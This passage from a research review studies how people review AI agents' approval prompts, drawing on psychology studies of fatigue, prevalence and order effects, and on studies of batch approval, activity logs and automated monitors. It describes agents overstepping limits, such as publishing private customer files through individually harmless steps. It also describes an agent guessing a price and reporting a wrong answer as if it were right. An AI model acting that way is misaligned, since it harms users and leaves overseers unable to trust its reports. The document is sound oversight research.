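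Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers found. English readers took longer over each case, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest this as one reason speeding up reduced their detection less. The two results may not conflict, though, since the English study couldn't rule out a decline as small as Norway's.

Other kinds of scan may tire people sooner. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* (2024), readers tended to raise fewer false alarms and miss more cancers when batches were larger, and their overall accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans. Each of these scans contains more images than a mammogram.

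Reviewers who hold up well for two hours may still be worse after ten. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours, 2% of the trainees' reports differed seriously from senior colleagues' final readings, compared with 1% earlier. A much larger study, of 2.9 million examinations, also found more serious discrepancies late in shifts.

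### Why rare problems are easy to miss

The multiple-decision model, which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues developed for visual search, explains how people can miss rare targets without losing sensitivity. A person searching an image picks one area and compares the evidence there with a decision threshold. If the evidence falls short, they move on to another area, until they reach a quitting threshold, where further search no longer seems worthwhile. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence from each area and give up sooner. Someone reviewing a long list of file changes could therefore miss a dangerous line by reading it and judging it harmless, or by stopping before they reach it.

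Demanding more evidence when danger is rare is partly rational. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.9 and considers a missed danger and a needless refusal equally bad. If half of all actions are dangerous, the best threshold catches 83% of the dangerous ones. If only 1% are dangerous, the best threshold is 2.4 standard deviations higher and catches 7%. The reviewer can still detect danger just as well, but at the original threshold almost every alarm would now be false. Keeping the catch rate at 83% makes sense only if a miss is about 99 times as bad as a needless refusal.

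Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that time on the task acts like low prevalence, raising the decision threshold and shortening the search. This describes their results well, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should move during a session, when cancer is no rarer at the 200th case than at the first. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a run of healthy images lowers the reader's expectation of finding cancer. However, about two in three runs of 40 women contain no cancer, and English readers examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they should learn nothing from another such run. A reviewer who has no idea how often an agent proposes something dangerous, by contrast, does learn something from 40 harmless prompts.

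Some evidence suggests that the mix of cases matters when people work with AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One version of the AI had learned from balanced data and the other from data with too many dengue cases. The unbalanced version made people worse at following correct advice and ignoring wrong advice. It also reinforced their tendency to neglect how common each disease is. This is only loosely relevant to rare dangers in an approval queue, because the imbalance was in the AI's training data and made a rare disease seem common.

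### Why did screening readers hold up when agent testers did not?

Anthropic's hired testers refused 17% of planted dangerous commands early in their sessions and 5% after 50 or more prompts. If their sensitivity stayed the same, their threshold for refusing rose by about 0.7 standard deviations. The English screening readers' threshold rose by only about 0.14, over a longer run of cases. A rise of that size would have lowered the testers' refusal rate from 17% to about 14%. So either the testers' threshold rose much more than the screening readers' did, or something besides their threshold changed.

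Prevalence can't be the main reason, because what they were looking for was rare for both groups. About one woman in 100 had cancer, and a tester who had already answered 50 harmless prompts was seeing the first dangerous one in 51. But screening readers know there are cancers to find, since someone who examines 5,000 women a year will come across about 50. The testers didn't know that anyone was measuring whether they caught dangerous commands, so they may have concluded from the early prompts that there was nothing to catch. This is conjecture, as Anthropic hasn't reported what the testers expected.

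Being able to set one's own pace probably doesn't separate the two groups well either. In Mackworth's experiment, the signal vanished whether or not the observer noticed it, whereas mammograms and approval prompts both stay available until someone responds. Pace may still matter when people are under pressure. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners in which detection of simulated threats held up at low and medium workloads but declined over time at high ones. Screening readers can also choose when to rest, while an agent's prompts arrive when the agent needs an answer, often while the developer is thinking about something else.

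Training seems more important for finding a faint tumour than for recognising a command that is clearly dangerous as written. The testers were professionals and could presumably have recognised most of the planted commands if they had read them carefully. Screening readers' training may still help by making it routine for them to look carefully at every image.

The stakes were different, because a missed cancer can kill a patient and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Refusing an action was also less convenient for the testers, since it could delay the coding they were there to do. A screening reader who recalls a woman passes her case on for further tests, or to colleagues who settle disagreements, and then opens the next one.

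Perhaps the most plausible explanation is that the reviewers had different main tasks. Screening readers are employed to judge images, while the testers were trying to code and had to answer each prompt before they could continue. In the two smaller experiments, people assigned to supervise an agent did catch more, but bad actions were also far more common there. No study described here gave the same people the same prompts both as their main job and as an interruption.

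Finally, differences in data collection may explain part of the contrast. The screening study followed readers through whole sessions and included more than 7,000 detected cancers. Anthropic's early and late testers were different people, so individual testers may not have got worse as they worked. This would not explain why the early group's catch rate was 17%.

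## How do other items in a batch shift the judgement of each one?

Researchers have found that neighbouring items can make a borderline item look better or worse. In an experiment with small batches of online comments, people missed more bad comments and wrongly rejected more good ones when other comments in the batch were bad. Nobody seems to have measured these effects in human approval of AI agents' actions. The evidence comes from dating, sport, exams, search engines and content moderation, so it can suggest what to look for in an approval queue but not how large the effects would be.

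The influence of neighbouring items can change from one prompt to the next, whereas fatigue and habituation build up over a session. Even a reviewer who has just had a break could approve a deletion because of the command before it.

### Contrast, assimilation and anchoring

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called `old-reports`. The deletion is harmless unless someone still needs the reports, and the reviewer isn't sure. Seeing this request alone, the reviewer would put its risk at 50 out of 100, and they refuse anything above 55. A simple way to write the influence of a neighbouring command is:

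judged risk = own risk + k × (neighbour's risk − own risk)

If k is zero, the neighbour has no influence. Contrast means that k is negative, so the reviewer judges the deletion to be further from its neighbour than it really is. Assimilation means that k is positive, so the reviewer judges it to be closer. The table shows the same request with k at minus one-fifth and plus one-fifth.

| What came before | Contrast (k = −0.2) | Assimilation (k = 0.2) |
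|---|---|---|
| An alarming command, with a risk of 90 | 42, approved | 58, refused |
| Several harmless commands, each with a risk of 10 | 58, refused | 42, approved |

Anchoring is one possible cause of assimilation. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) defines it as a bias in which people start from an initial value and don't adjust it enough. For example, a reviewer who would score a command 50 on its own, but who starts from the previous command's 90 and adjusts only four-fifths of the way, ends up at 58. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), which deals with people who anchor on an AI's recommendation, explains that adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop once they reach a plausible answer. Stopping there can be a reasonable way to trade accuracy for time.

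Starting from a nearby value can be reasonable. Collins points out in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* that someone bidding for a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door. In a classic demonstration, by contrast, people saw a wheel stop at a number before they estimated a percentage, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number carried no information, so any influence it had on their estimates was an error.

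An agent's previous command is relevant to judging its next one. If the agent has just tried something alarming, its next request deserves more suspicion. Assimilation, in which the reviewer judges a request as more like the one before it, would rightly increase that suspicion, though perhaps too much. Contrast, in which the reviewer judges it as less like the one before, would wrongly make them more lenient.

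Shifts of this size matter mainly for borderline actions. Suppose k is 0.2 and each action's neighbour is random, and usually safe. The neighbour then adds noise to every judgement, lowering a d′ of 1.9 to about 1.84. A reviewer who still wrongly refused 5% of safe actions would catch about 58% of dangerous ones instead of 60%. The loss could be larger if dangerous actions tended to follow especially harmless ones.

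### Dates, dives and exams

In speed dating, people meet a series of partners for a few minutes each and decide whether they would like to see each one again. Bhargava and Fisman (2014), in *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions*, found that people were less likely to say yes if the previous partner had been more attractive. Only recent partners had this effect, so Bhargava and Fisman interpret it as an error of perception, rather than a result of people learning about the other partners or limiting how often they said yes. The effect came almost entirely from men's decisions.

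A version of the article listed as Bhargava (2012) adds that the effect grew linearly with the previous partner's attractiveness. This is good evidence for contrast over the gambler's fallacy, because the gambler's fallacy depends on the previous verdict, not on how good the previous item was. The effect was also stronger for moderately attractive partners, much as umpires alternated more on borderline pitches. It weakened somewhat with experience.

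Olympic diving judges showed contrast too. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* analysed the 2012 and 2016 Games and found that a dive scored higher after a poor dive and lower after a high-scoring one. Most of the effects were medium-sized, according to The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence*.

Gymnastics judges, by contrast, may assimilate a performance to the one before it, scoring the two more alike than they should. Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner (2006) proposed this in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison*, and the diving article describes earlier research as finding assimilation in gymnasts' scores. But the order of gymnasts isn't random. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) note in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that coaches arrange their teams by talent, with the best gymnast last. This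 puts gymnasts of similar ability next to each other, so neighbouring scores would be alike even if the judges were perfect, and any estimate of assimilation has to allow for that.

Experiments on exam grading avoid the problem because the researcher decides who comes first. In *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments* (2004), Haar traces the question to his own finals. He and two friends always took their oral exams on the same day and could choose the order, but they never worked out whether the strongest should go first to impress the examiners or last to avoid making the others look bad.

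In three experiments, Haar asked people to grade two students one after the other, and varied whether the first was good or bad. Before grading, they did an apparently unrelated task that led them to look for either similarities or differences. Those looking for similarities were more likely to move the second student's grade towards the first's, while those looking for differences were more likely to move it away. Overall, the shift towards the first student's grade, called assimilation, was the stronger effect.

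The theory behind these experiments comes from the psychologist Thomas Mussweiler. He argues in *'Everything is relative'* that people checking whether two things are alike selectively look for similarities, and so find more of them, while people checking whether they differ look for differences. Haar saw signs of such a search when he let graders choose the exam questions. They asked harder questions of a student they expected to do well, particularly early in the exam, and then adjusted as the answers came in. Mussweiler and Plessner examined Haar's dissertation and co-authored the gymnastics article, so these results don't come from independent research groups.

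If the theory holds for approvals, the direction of the effect depends on what the reviewer looks for in a command. After refusing a command to delete shared branches, a developer might look for the same mistake in the next deletion and refuse it too. Or they might notice that the next deletion affects only their own laptop and, relieved, approve it before checking what else it deletes.

### Documents and applications

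Search companies and researchers employ assessors to judge how relevant documents are to a query. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues reported that assessors who began with documents of low relevance rated later documents higher than assessors who began with more relevant ones. They called this threshold priming, which suggests that the earlier documents change the assessor's standard for relevance rather than their understanding of the current document. After several poor documents, a mediocre one is enough to count as relevant. Likewise, a reviewer who has just seen several terrible commands might set a higher threshold for calling the next one dangerous.

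Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, ran a similar test on AI models. They placed the same documents, with a true relevance of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, after either perfect 3s or irrelevant 0s. They repeated this 20 times for each of ten queries, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. When four 3s or 0s came before four 2s, all the models tended to score the 2s lower after the 3s than after the 0s. With eight of each, the larger Llama model did the reverse.

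A language model doesn't get tired or bored, so contrast evidently doesn't require either. The result also matters when a second AI model approves an agent's actions, at least if that model sees several actions together. But the models tested are much weaker than current ones. They also never judged each document alone, so the 3s may have lowered later scores, the 0s may have raised them, or both.

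Researchers have built tools to address two opposite effects in college admissions, anchoring and contrast. *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) studies reviewers who anchor on their own recent decisions, and proposes an algorithm that identifies anchored decisions and reduces their dependence on earlier ones. *BiasEye* (2024) describes contrast, where a reviewer judges the same application differently depending on the applications next to it. Reviewers often go back and change their scores by hand, which is difficult because they forget details and look for evidence that they were right the first time. Someone approving an agent's actions usually can't revise a decision, because the agent runs the command as soon as they allow it.

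### Batches of five comments

The closest study to an approval queue comes from LinkedIn, which had online workers look for inappropriate comments such as spam and insults. Like people answering approval prompts, the workers made yes-or-no decisions about items that were mostly acceptable. They saw up to five comments on the same post at once and worked from written definitions and examples.

Zhuang and Young (2015), in *Leveraging In-Batch Annotation Bias for Crowdsourced Active Learning*, describe a comment that contained a few words and a link to a video. Workers accepted it when the other four comments in the batch linked to the same video, but rejected it when it was the only comment in the batch with a link.

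Zhuang and Young then tested the effect of neighbours directly by putting each comment into batches with fewer or more inappropriate neighbours, chosen at random from the same post. Trained employees had already judged the comments, and their judgements served as the right answers for comparison.

When at least two of the four neighbouring comments were inappropriate, workers were less likely to catch an inappropriate comment and more likely to reject an acceptable one. A change in the decision threshold would have moved the rates of correct and false rejections in the same direction, so the workers apparently became worse at telling good comments from bad. Contrast could explain the missed comments, since a bad comment stands out less among other bad ones. The false rejections look more like assimilation, in which workers judge an acceptable comment to be more like the bad ones around it.

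Batching also had an advantage, because workers wrongly rejected fewer acceptable comments when they saw them with others than alone. The catch rate did not change significantly. Zhuang and Young suggest that neighbouring comments can act as examples and remind workers of the rules.

If the same thing happened with an agent's actions, batches with several dangerous actions would be the hardest to review correctly. Such batches could be common if an agent had misunderstood its instructions. But unlike unrelated comments, those actions might also help the reviewer spot the misunderstanding.

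### Correcting for the rest of the batch

To measure the influence of the whole batch, Zhuang and Young modelled all five verdicts together. In their model, the probability of a particular set of verdicts is proportional to:

exp(evidence from each comment + β for the number of comments rejected)

The evidence comes from the features of each comment. Each possible number of rejections, from none to five, has its own β, and a high β means that workers favour that number whatever the comments contain.

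Suppose a worker has firmly rejected four comments and would have a 50% chance of rejecting the fifth if it appeared alone. If the β for five rejections is 1 higher than the β for four, the odds of rejecting the fifth are e to 1, so the chance of rejection rises to 73%. If the worker has instead accepted the other four, and the β for no rejections is 1 higher than the β for one, the chance falls to 27%.

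Zhuang and Young fitted the model to 6,121 sets of verdicts on 1,000 batches. The β was highest for rejecting none of the comments or all of them, which suggests that workers tended to treat a batch as a whole. The result may overstate this tendency, because comments on the same post can be alike in ways that the features miss. For example, a post that attracts a lot of spam would produce batches in which all five comments really were inappropriate.

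They used the model of workers' bias to choose batches whose likely verdicts would be most useful for training an automatic filter. When the filter was set so that 95% of the comments it flagged were inappropriate, it found an average of 52% of all inappropriate comments. A filter trained on batches chosen by the same method, but without the model, found 37.5%.

Zhuang, Parameswaran and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches*, went further and corrected the verdicts themselves. They assumed that, for each batch, a worker either judges every comment separately or ranks the comments from most to least suspicious, decides how many to reject, and rejects that many from the top. The ranking is partly random, but a comment with a higher underlying score is more likely to come near the top.

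According to the fitted model, workers judged comments separately 79% of the time and ranked them the rest of the time. When they ranked them, they rejected none of the five in more than 60% of cases and only one in about 25%. So workers accepted everything in at least one batch in eight (21% × 60%), regardless of what it contained. If people approved an agent's actions in the same way, their catch rate could not exceed about 87%, however skilled they were at recognising danger.

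In this model, the expectation that bad comments are rare reduces the chance of catching a bad comment more than the other comments in the batch do. Suppose a batch has one comment that a worker would reject 90% of the time if judging it separately, and four that they would each reject 10% of the time. Using the fitted figures, and assuming that workers never reject more than two comments when ranking, the chance of catching the bad comment is about 78%. Replacing one of the good comments with a second bad one lowers this only to about 76%.

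To correct the verdicts, Zhuang and colleagues estimated the underlying scores that would make the workers' actual answers most likely, given how workers deal with batches. They then classified a comment as inappropriate if its score was above 0.5. This caught 87% of the inappropriate comments. A majority vote caught less than 80%. Tuning the share of votes needed for rejection on comments with known answers raised that to about 85%.

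Collecting more votes does not replace this correction. In simulations, majority voting became less accurate as workers labelled more batches, because they all shared the same bias, so their errors didn't cancel out.

The method would be hard to use for approvals because an approval prompt usually gets one answer from one person, who sees it with one set of other prompts. In the test data, each of the 651 comments appeared in about 40 of the 5,267 batches on average. A company could still estimate the bias by showing the same harmless test actions in many different batches, but it couldn't confidently correct an individual verdict.

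### When does contrast win, and when does assimilation?

The most common explanation for these shifts is similarity. The Conversation's article on judging in sequence describes evidence that judges rate an item closer to the previous one if the two seem alike (assimilation), and further from it if they seem different enough (contrast). But similarity doesn't always lead to assimilation, as the asylum judges showed. At LinkedIn, the comment with a link looked more acceptable among other comments with links, even though the workers rejected two of those.

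If large differences cause contrast and small ones cause assimilation, the effect should change direction as the neighbour becomes more extreme. The speed-dating results don't fit this well, because the effect was linear, so the more attractive the previous partner was, the worse the next one was judged. People may have compared their dates differently from how judges compare gymnasts, but no experiment described here varied how much the items differed while keeping the task the same.

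Having to give an answer may also matter. The Conversation's *Dating apps* describes a 2021 experiment in which people looked at one face without rating it, then rated the next. Their ratings moved away from the attractiveness of the first face. In a 2016 experiment, people judged every face in a sequence as attractive or unattractive, and their answers showed assimilation. Perhaps seeing an item pushes the next judgement away from it, while giving an answer pulls the next judgement towards that answer. If so, a command that an agent runs without asking could affect a reviewer differently from an identical command that the reviewer has just approved.

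A fixed standard should reduce both effects. A reviewer can apply a rule such as "never delete a shared branch" without comparing the command with the previous one. However, LinkedIn's workers had written rules and were still influenced by neighbouring comments, so rules probably help most when they leave little to interpretation. Unkelbach and Memmert report that judges in singing contests and figure skating avoid extreme scores early on, apparently because they haven't yet settled how to use the scale. A reviewer who has to rate the severity of each action might do the same, while one who can only allow or refuse has no middle option.

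### Order within one item

Order can also matter within a single item, if the reviewer sees a summary and the details one after the other. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested this with 278 people who imagined buying four products for a friend on Amazon. Everyone saw the product description first. Half then saw an AI-written summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews before the summary. After each step, participants rated, on a five-point scale, their attitude to the product, and also rated how likely they were to buy it.

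The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes contradicted each other. The table shows how far attitudes moved, on average, towards the view in the summary, in points on the attitude scale, calculated from the published regression.

| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Positive | 0.3 | 0.2 |

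A negative summary had more than twice as much effect when it came before the reviews as when it came after them. Positive summaries had little effect in either position, probably partly because the seller's description had already given people a good impression. The reviews changed people's ratings by about the same amount whether they came before or after the summary.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring on the summary, which only the reviews could displace. But part of the pattern is reasonable, because people can still learn a lot from the reviews after reading the summary, but less from the summary after reading the reviews. Comparing the final ratings of people who had seen the same material in different orders would help show a bias, but the main analysis measured how much people's ratings changed after each step.

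People often didn't notice the summary's influence. It moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. If people who approve an agent's actions are similar, asking them whether they rely on the agent's description wouldn't be a good way to find out.

An approval prompt also pairs a summary with the details, here the command itself. The Amazon results suggest that a prominent warning would influence a reviewer more if it came before the command than after it. Reassuring descriptions seem less of a concern, since positive summaries barely influenced people. But many developers would find a long command harder to check than four product reviews, so a misleading description could do more harm in a prompt than it did in the experiment.

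## Is it safer to approve actions one at a time or in groups?

Which approach is safer probably depends on whether the danger lies in one action or in several actions together. If an agent asks to delete a team's shared branches, a separate prompt lets the reviewer refuse the deletion and allow everything else. But if an agent copies customer records into a folder and later publishes that folder, each prompt may look harmless on its own, so the reviewer needs to see them together. No experiment seems to have varied only the number of agent actions approved at once, so the evidence is indirect.

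Grouping actions usually changes both what the reviewer sees and how many actions each decision covers, but these can be changed separately. For example, a reviewer can see the last ten steps and still decide only on the next one.

### The case for each

When actions are approved one at a time, a reviewer can refuse a risky one without losing useful ones. Suppose a dangerous action does 26 times as much harm as a needless refusal. To minimise expected harm, a reviewer should refuse any single action with more than a 1 in 27 chance of being dangerous, or about 4%. If the same action comes in a group with nine useful ones, and the reviewer must allow or refuse all ten, refusing also loses the nine useful actions. It is then worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 10 in 27, or 37%. A sensible reviewer would therefore approve many actions in the group that they would refuse alone.

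Some interfaces avoid this by accepting more than a yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, gives the example of the coding agent Devin, which lets users attach comments or changes when they review a plan. If the reviewer can strike out one line of ten, refusing that line is no harder than if it had been presented alone.

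A plan that covers a group of actions, such as "Clean up branches", can also be too vague to check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a command.

The main problem with approving actions one at a time is the number of prompts. Zhong and colleagues found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of those 105, the problem was automatic approval. Some users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

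Refusing a single action may also block less than the reviewer intends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A developer who refuses one deletion command probably doesn't want the agent to find another way to delete the same files.

Approving actions in groups interrupts the reviewer less often and can show what each action is for. Installing a package may look arbitrary until the reviewer sees that the next step is a test that needs it. However, neighbouring items can distort how reviewers judge each one, as they did for LinkedIn's comment reviewers.

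### Why do people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts?

Anthropic takes the gap between these two rates from Claude Code users as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show that people would catch more dangerous actions if they saw the same actions in groups.

A plan gives the developer more to object to than a single prompt does. If a developer had a 3% chance of objecting to each action, independently of the others, they would object to at least one action in about 39% of 16-action plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). They could therefore reject 39% of such plans without looking at any step more closely than they look at a single prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how many actions a typical plan covers.

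Plans also come at a better time, before the agent has changed anything, so asking for a different plan wastes little work. A permission prompt interrupts a job the developer wants finished. Developers in plan mode have also often chosen to see a plan first, whereas few people ask for more permission prompts.

People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that lets people edit its plan before it starts. Seven added personal preferences at the planning stage. A developer might likewise reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, but would probably have few such preferences about a request to run the tests. Someone who rejected 39% of plans purely on taste would still catch 39% of the dangerous ones by chance.

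### Ten harmless steps that publish private data

Suppose a company asks an agent to put a chart of its monthly support requests on its public website, without any customer details. The agent takes ten steps:

1. create a private folder called `chart`
2. export last year's support requests to a private file, `requests.csv`
3. copy `requests.csv` into `chart`
4. install a package for drawing charts
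5. write a script that counts the requests in each month
6. run the script, which saves a picture in `chart`
7. write a web page that displays the picture
8. add the page and the `chart` folder to the files that make up the website
9. build the website on the developer's computer
10. publish the website

The public website now has the chart the company wanted, but it also has `requests.csv`, which exposes customers' names, email addresses and complaints to anyone who finds the file's address. Steps 3, 8 and 10 together cause this harm, but no step is harmful by itself. Copying a private file into a private folder exposes nothing, websites often include folders of pictures, and the user asked the agent to publish the result.

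| What the reviewer approves | What they can see | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten single prompts | The exact wording of each step | The folder in step 8 still contains the file from step 3 |
| A plan: "Count the requests, draw a chart, publish it" | The purpose, and that something based on customer data will become public | The agent will publish the raw file as well |
| A list of all ten steps | Both the copied file and the published folder | Three of the ten lines are connected |

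If the reviewer approved each action separately, they would have to remember at step 8 what the agent put in the folder at step 3, perhaps after half an hour of other work. The plan lets them ask exactly what will become public before the agent touches any data. But the agent may not have chosen a folder when it writes the plan, so even a careful reader couldn't find the mistake in it.

The full list contains all the evidence, but agents usually choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so they can't always list ten steps in advance. In this case, the agent could carry out the first nine steps, which change only private files, and show the whole list before publishing. That wouldn't be safe if an early step were irreversible because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues, asking for approval after an irreversible action only notifies people and gives them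 no control over it.

### Showing the history but asking about one action

Hossain and colleagues tested ways of helping people notice this kind of danger. They distinguish local violations, where the proposed action breaks a rule by itself, from cumulative ones, where it breaks a rule only when combined with earlier steps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees a normal prompt has no reason to refuse.

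The 80 volunteers, 20 on each of the four interfaces, made 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps.

The first three interfaces showed people increasing detail, from a short description of the pending action to a full log of earlier steps. The last contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and showed their combined effect above the buttons. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether that broke the rule.

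| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′, from these rates | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| Linked events | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

People with more information refused more legitimate requests as well as more unsafe ones, so they may have become more cautious in general. But the rise in sensitivity (d′) suggests they also got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Reading the extra evidence at least doubled the time they took.

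Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence rather than from linking it. After adjustment, people with linked events approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more. They approved legitimate requests 1.7 points less often, with an interval from 10.9 points less to 7.5 points more. Linking may therefore have helped, but it may also have made people refuse more legitimate requests.

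Linking the events didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the linked events. The leak of customer records is this kind of violation, so one sentence above the buttons might not be enough to explain it.

Everyone in this experiment decided on one pending action at a time, so it didn't compare single prompts with groups. But the results suggest that reviewers can benefit from seeing earlier actions while still deciding on each action separately. Half the requests were unsafe, so the experiment doesn't show whether reviewers would keep reading a long log with each of 200 prompts if most were harmless.

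Software also has to work out which earlier steps are relevant. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files an agent used to make other files. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. It caught 69 of the 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of earlier steps. An automated reviewer that judges actions one at a time can therefore miss cumulative violations, much as a person can.

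### Giving one verdict on a whole run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft Research, ran three studies with 12 people each. Participants instead judged whole runs of actions by Magentic-UI, the team's web-browsing agent, which records its steps in a trace with screenshots and summaries.

In one task from the first study, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent guessed the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many mainly checked the final answer.

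The second study tried shorter summaries of finished runs. People recognized the agent's wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the wrong answers in the list's tasks may simply have been easier to spot. Still, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. The same could easily happen with the customer records, because counting requests, drawing a chart and publishing it is also a reasonable process.

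The last study compared the ordinary trace with a new interface built around the list of requirements and assumptions. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace. But the published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each, a catch rate of 54%. The small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

With the new interface, people who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, and people who missed one were more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. These differences are uncertain with only 12 participants, but they are a reason not to judge a grouped display by how quickly or confidently people review it.

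### What psychology suggests about groups

Experiments on joint and separate evaluation seem at first to favour approving actions in groups. Hsee's evaluability hypothesis holds that people who see one option alone rely on whatever they can judge most easily. For example, people who see only one serving of ice cream will pay more for a small portion that overflows a small cup than for a larger portion in a large, underfilled cup, but those who see both will pay more for the larger portion.

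Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, tested a similar idea in simulated hiring. The 554 people who played employers could accept a candidate for a maths or word-search task or take someone at random from the pool, and their pay depended on how well that person did. The candidates had scored 9 or 10 in an earlier round, where the average was 10. Employers who saw one candidate relied more on gender stereotypes, even though men and women didn't differ significantly at either task. Employers who saw a man and a woman side by side, one with a 9 and the other with a 10, relied more on the scores.

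A comparison could also help someone reviewing an agent's actions. A developer may not know whether deleting 4,000 files is excessive until they see a way to do the same job that deletes only 40. But the ice creams and the candidates were competing options, whereas the steps in a batch are usually parts of one job. The research therefore supports showing alternatives to a step more than it supports grouping steps into a batch.

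Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2020), in *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations*, had people choose either one item or a whole set. In the first experiment, 500 people imagined hiring for a technology company. Those who filled one job chose a woman 7.4% of the time, while those who filled five jobs at once chose women 18.0% of the time. In another experiment, 598 people recommended authors for an English course. Women made up 24.0% of the authors recommended singly and 29.5% of those recommended in sets of five. The hiring difference remained when the people filling one job also made four unrelated decisions, so fatigue doesn't explain it.

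Chang and colleagues explain that diversity is a property of a group, so people hardly think about it when they choose one person. The danger in the ten-step example is also a property of the group, since no single step exposes the customer records. But the effect shrank when they drew people's attention to diversity, so a prompt to approve one action might work as well as a prompt to approve a group if it drew attention to the actions' combined result.

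People may also consider decisions separately when they should consider them together, which economists call narrow bracketing. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) classified 67% to 78% of people as narrow bracketers across three experiments, which included rounds with two linked decisions. Listing ten steps on one screen might therefore not be enough to make reviewers think about the steps' combined effect.

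Judging cases in groups can also create expectations that affect later judgments. In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) analysed 9,323 interviews of applicants to an American business school by 31 interviewers. Each interviewer saw an average of 4.5 applicants per interview day and scored them from 1 to 5. When the average score earlier in the day was 0.75 points higher, the next applicant scored about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, an admissions test, to make up the difference.

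Simonsohn and Gino argue that interviewers wanted each day's scores to resemble the usual mix, even though a day is an arbitrary group. The effect grew as the day went on and fewer interviews remained to balance the scores. Contrast between applicants seems a less likely explanation, because scores for specific qualities such as communication showed no clear effect. Applicants' test scores and work experience also did not suggest that weaker applicants tended to follow stronger ones.

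Gino, who provided the data, was later accused of falsifying data in other papers and denies the allegations. A partial check of the files found no sign of tampering, Simonsohn reports on Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where Gino's co-authors describe the origins of their joint data.

If reviewers of an agent's actions had similar expectations, batch size could affect how many actions they refuse. Suppose 5% of actions deserve refusal and a reviewer sees 20 at a time, and so expects to refuse about one per batch. By chance, about 26% of batches would contain two or more bad actions, and the reviewer might hesitate to refuse the second. The effect would probably be small for a clearly dangerous action, since the interviewers' scores moved by less than a tenth of a point.

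### The closest tests of group size

A standing rule is the broadest form of group approval, because one answer covers every future action of a certain kind. Yan asked 35 people to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They supervised the same simulated day as the people who were asked about all 18 actions. They answered 10.9 prompts on average, but their rules and refusals together blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the people who were asked about every action.

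The rules themselves let through few of the overreaching actions. People set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and a person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Setting some rules may have made people feel safer about approving the remaining actions. The experiment can't show this, because the interfaces differed in several ways and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules.

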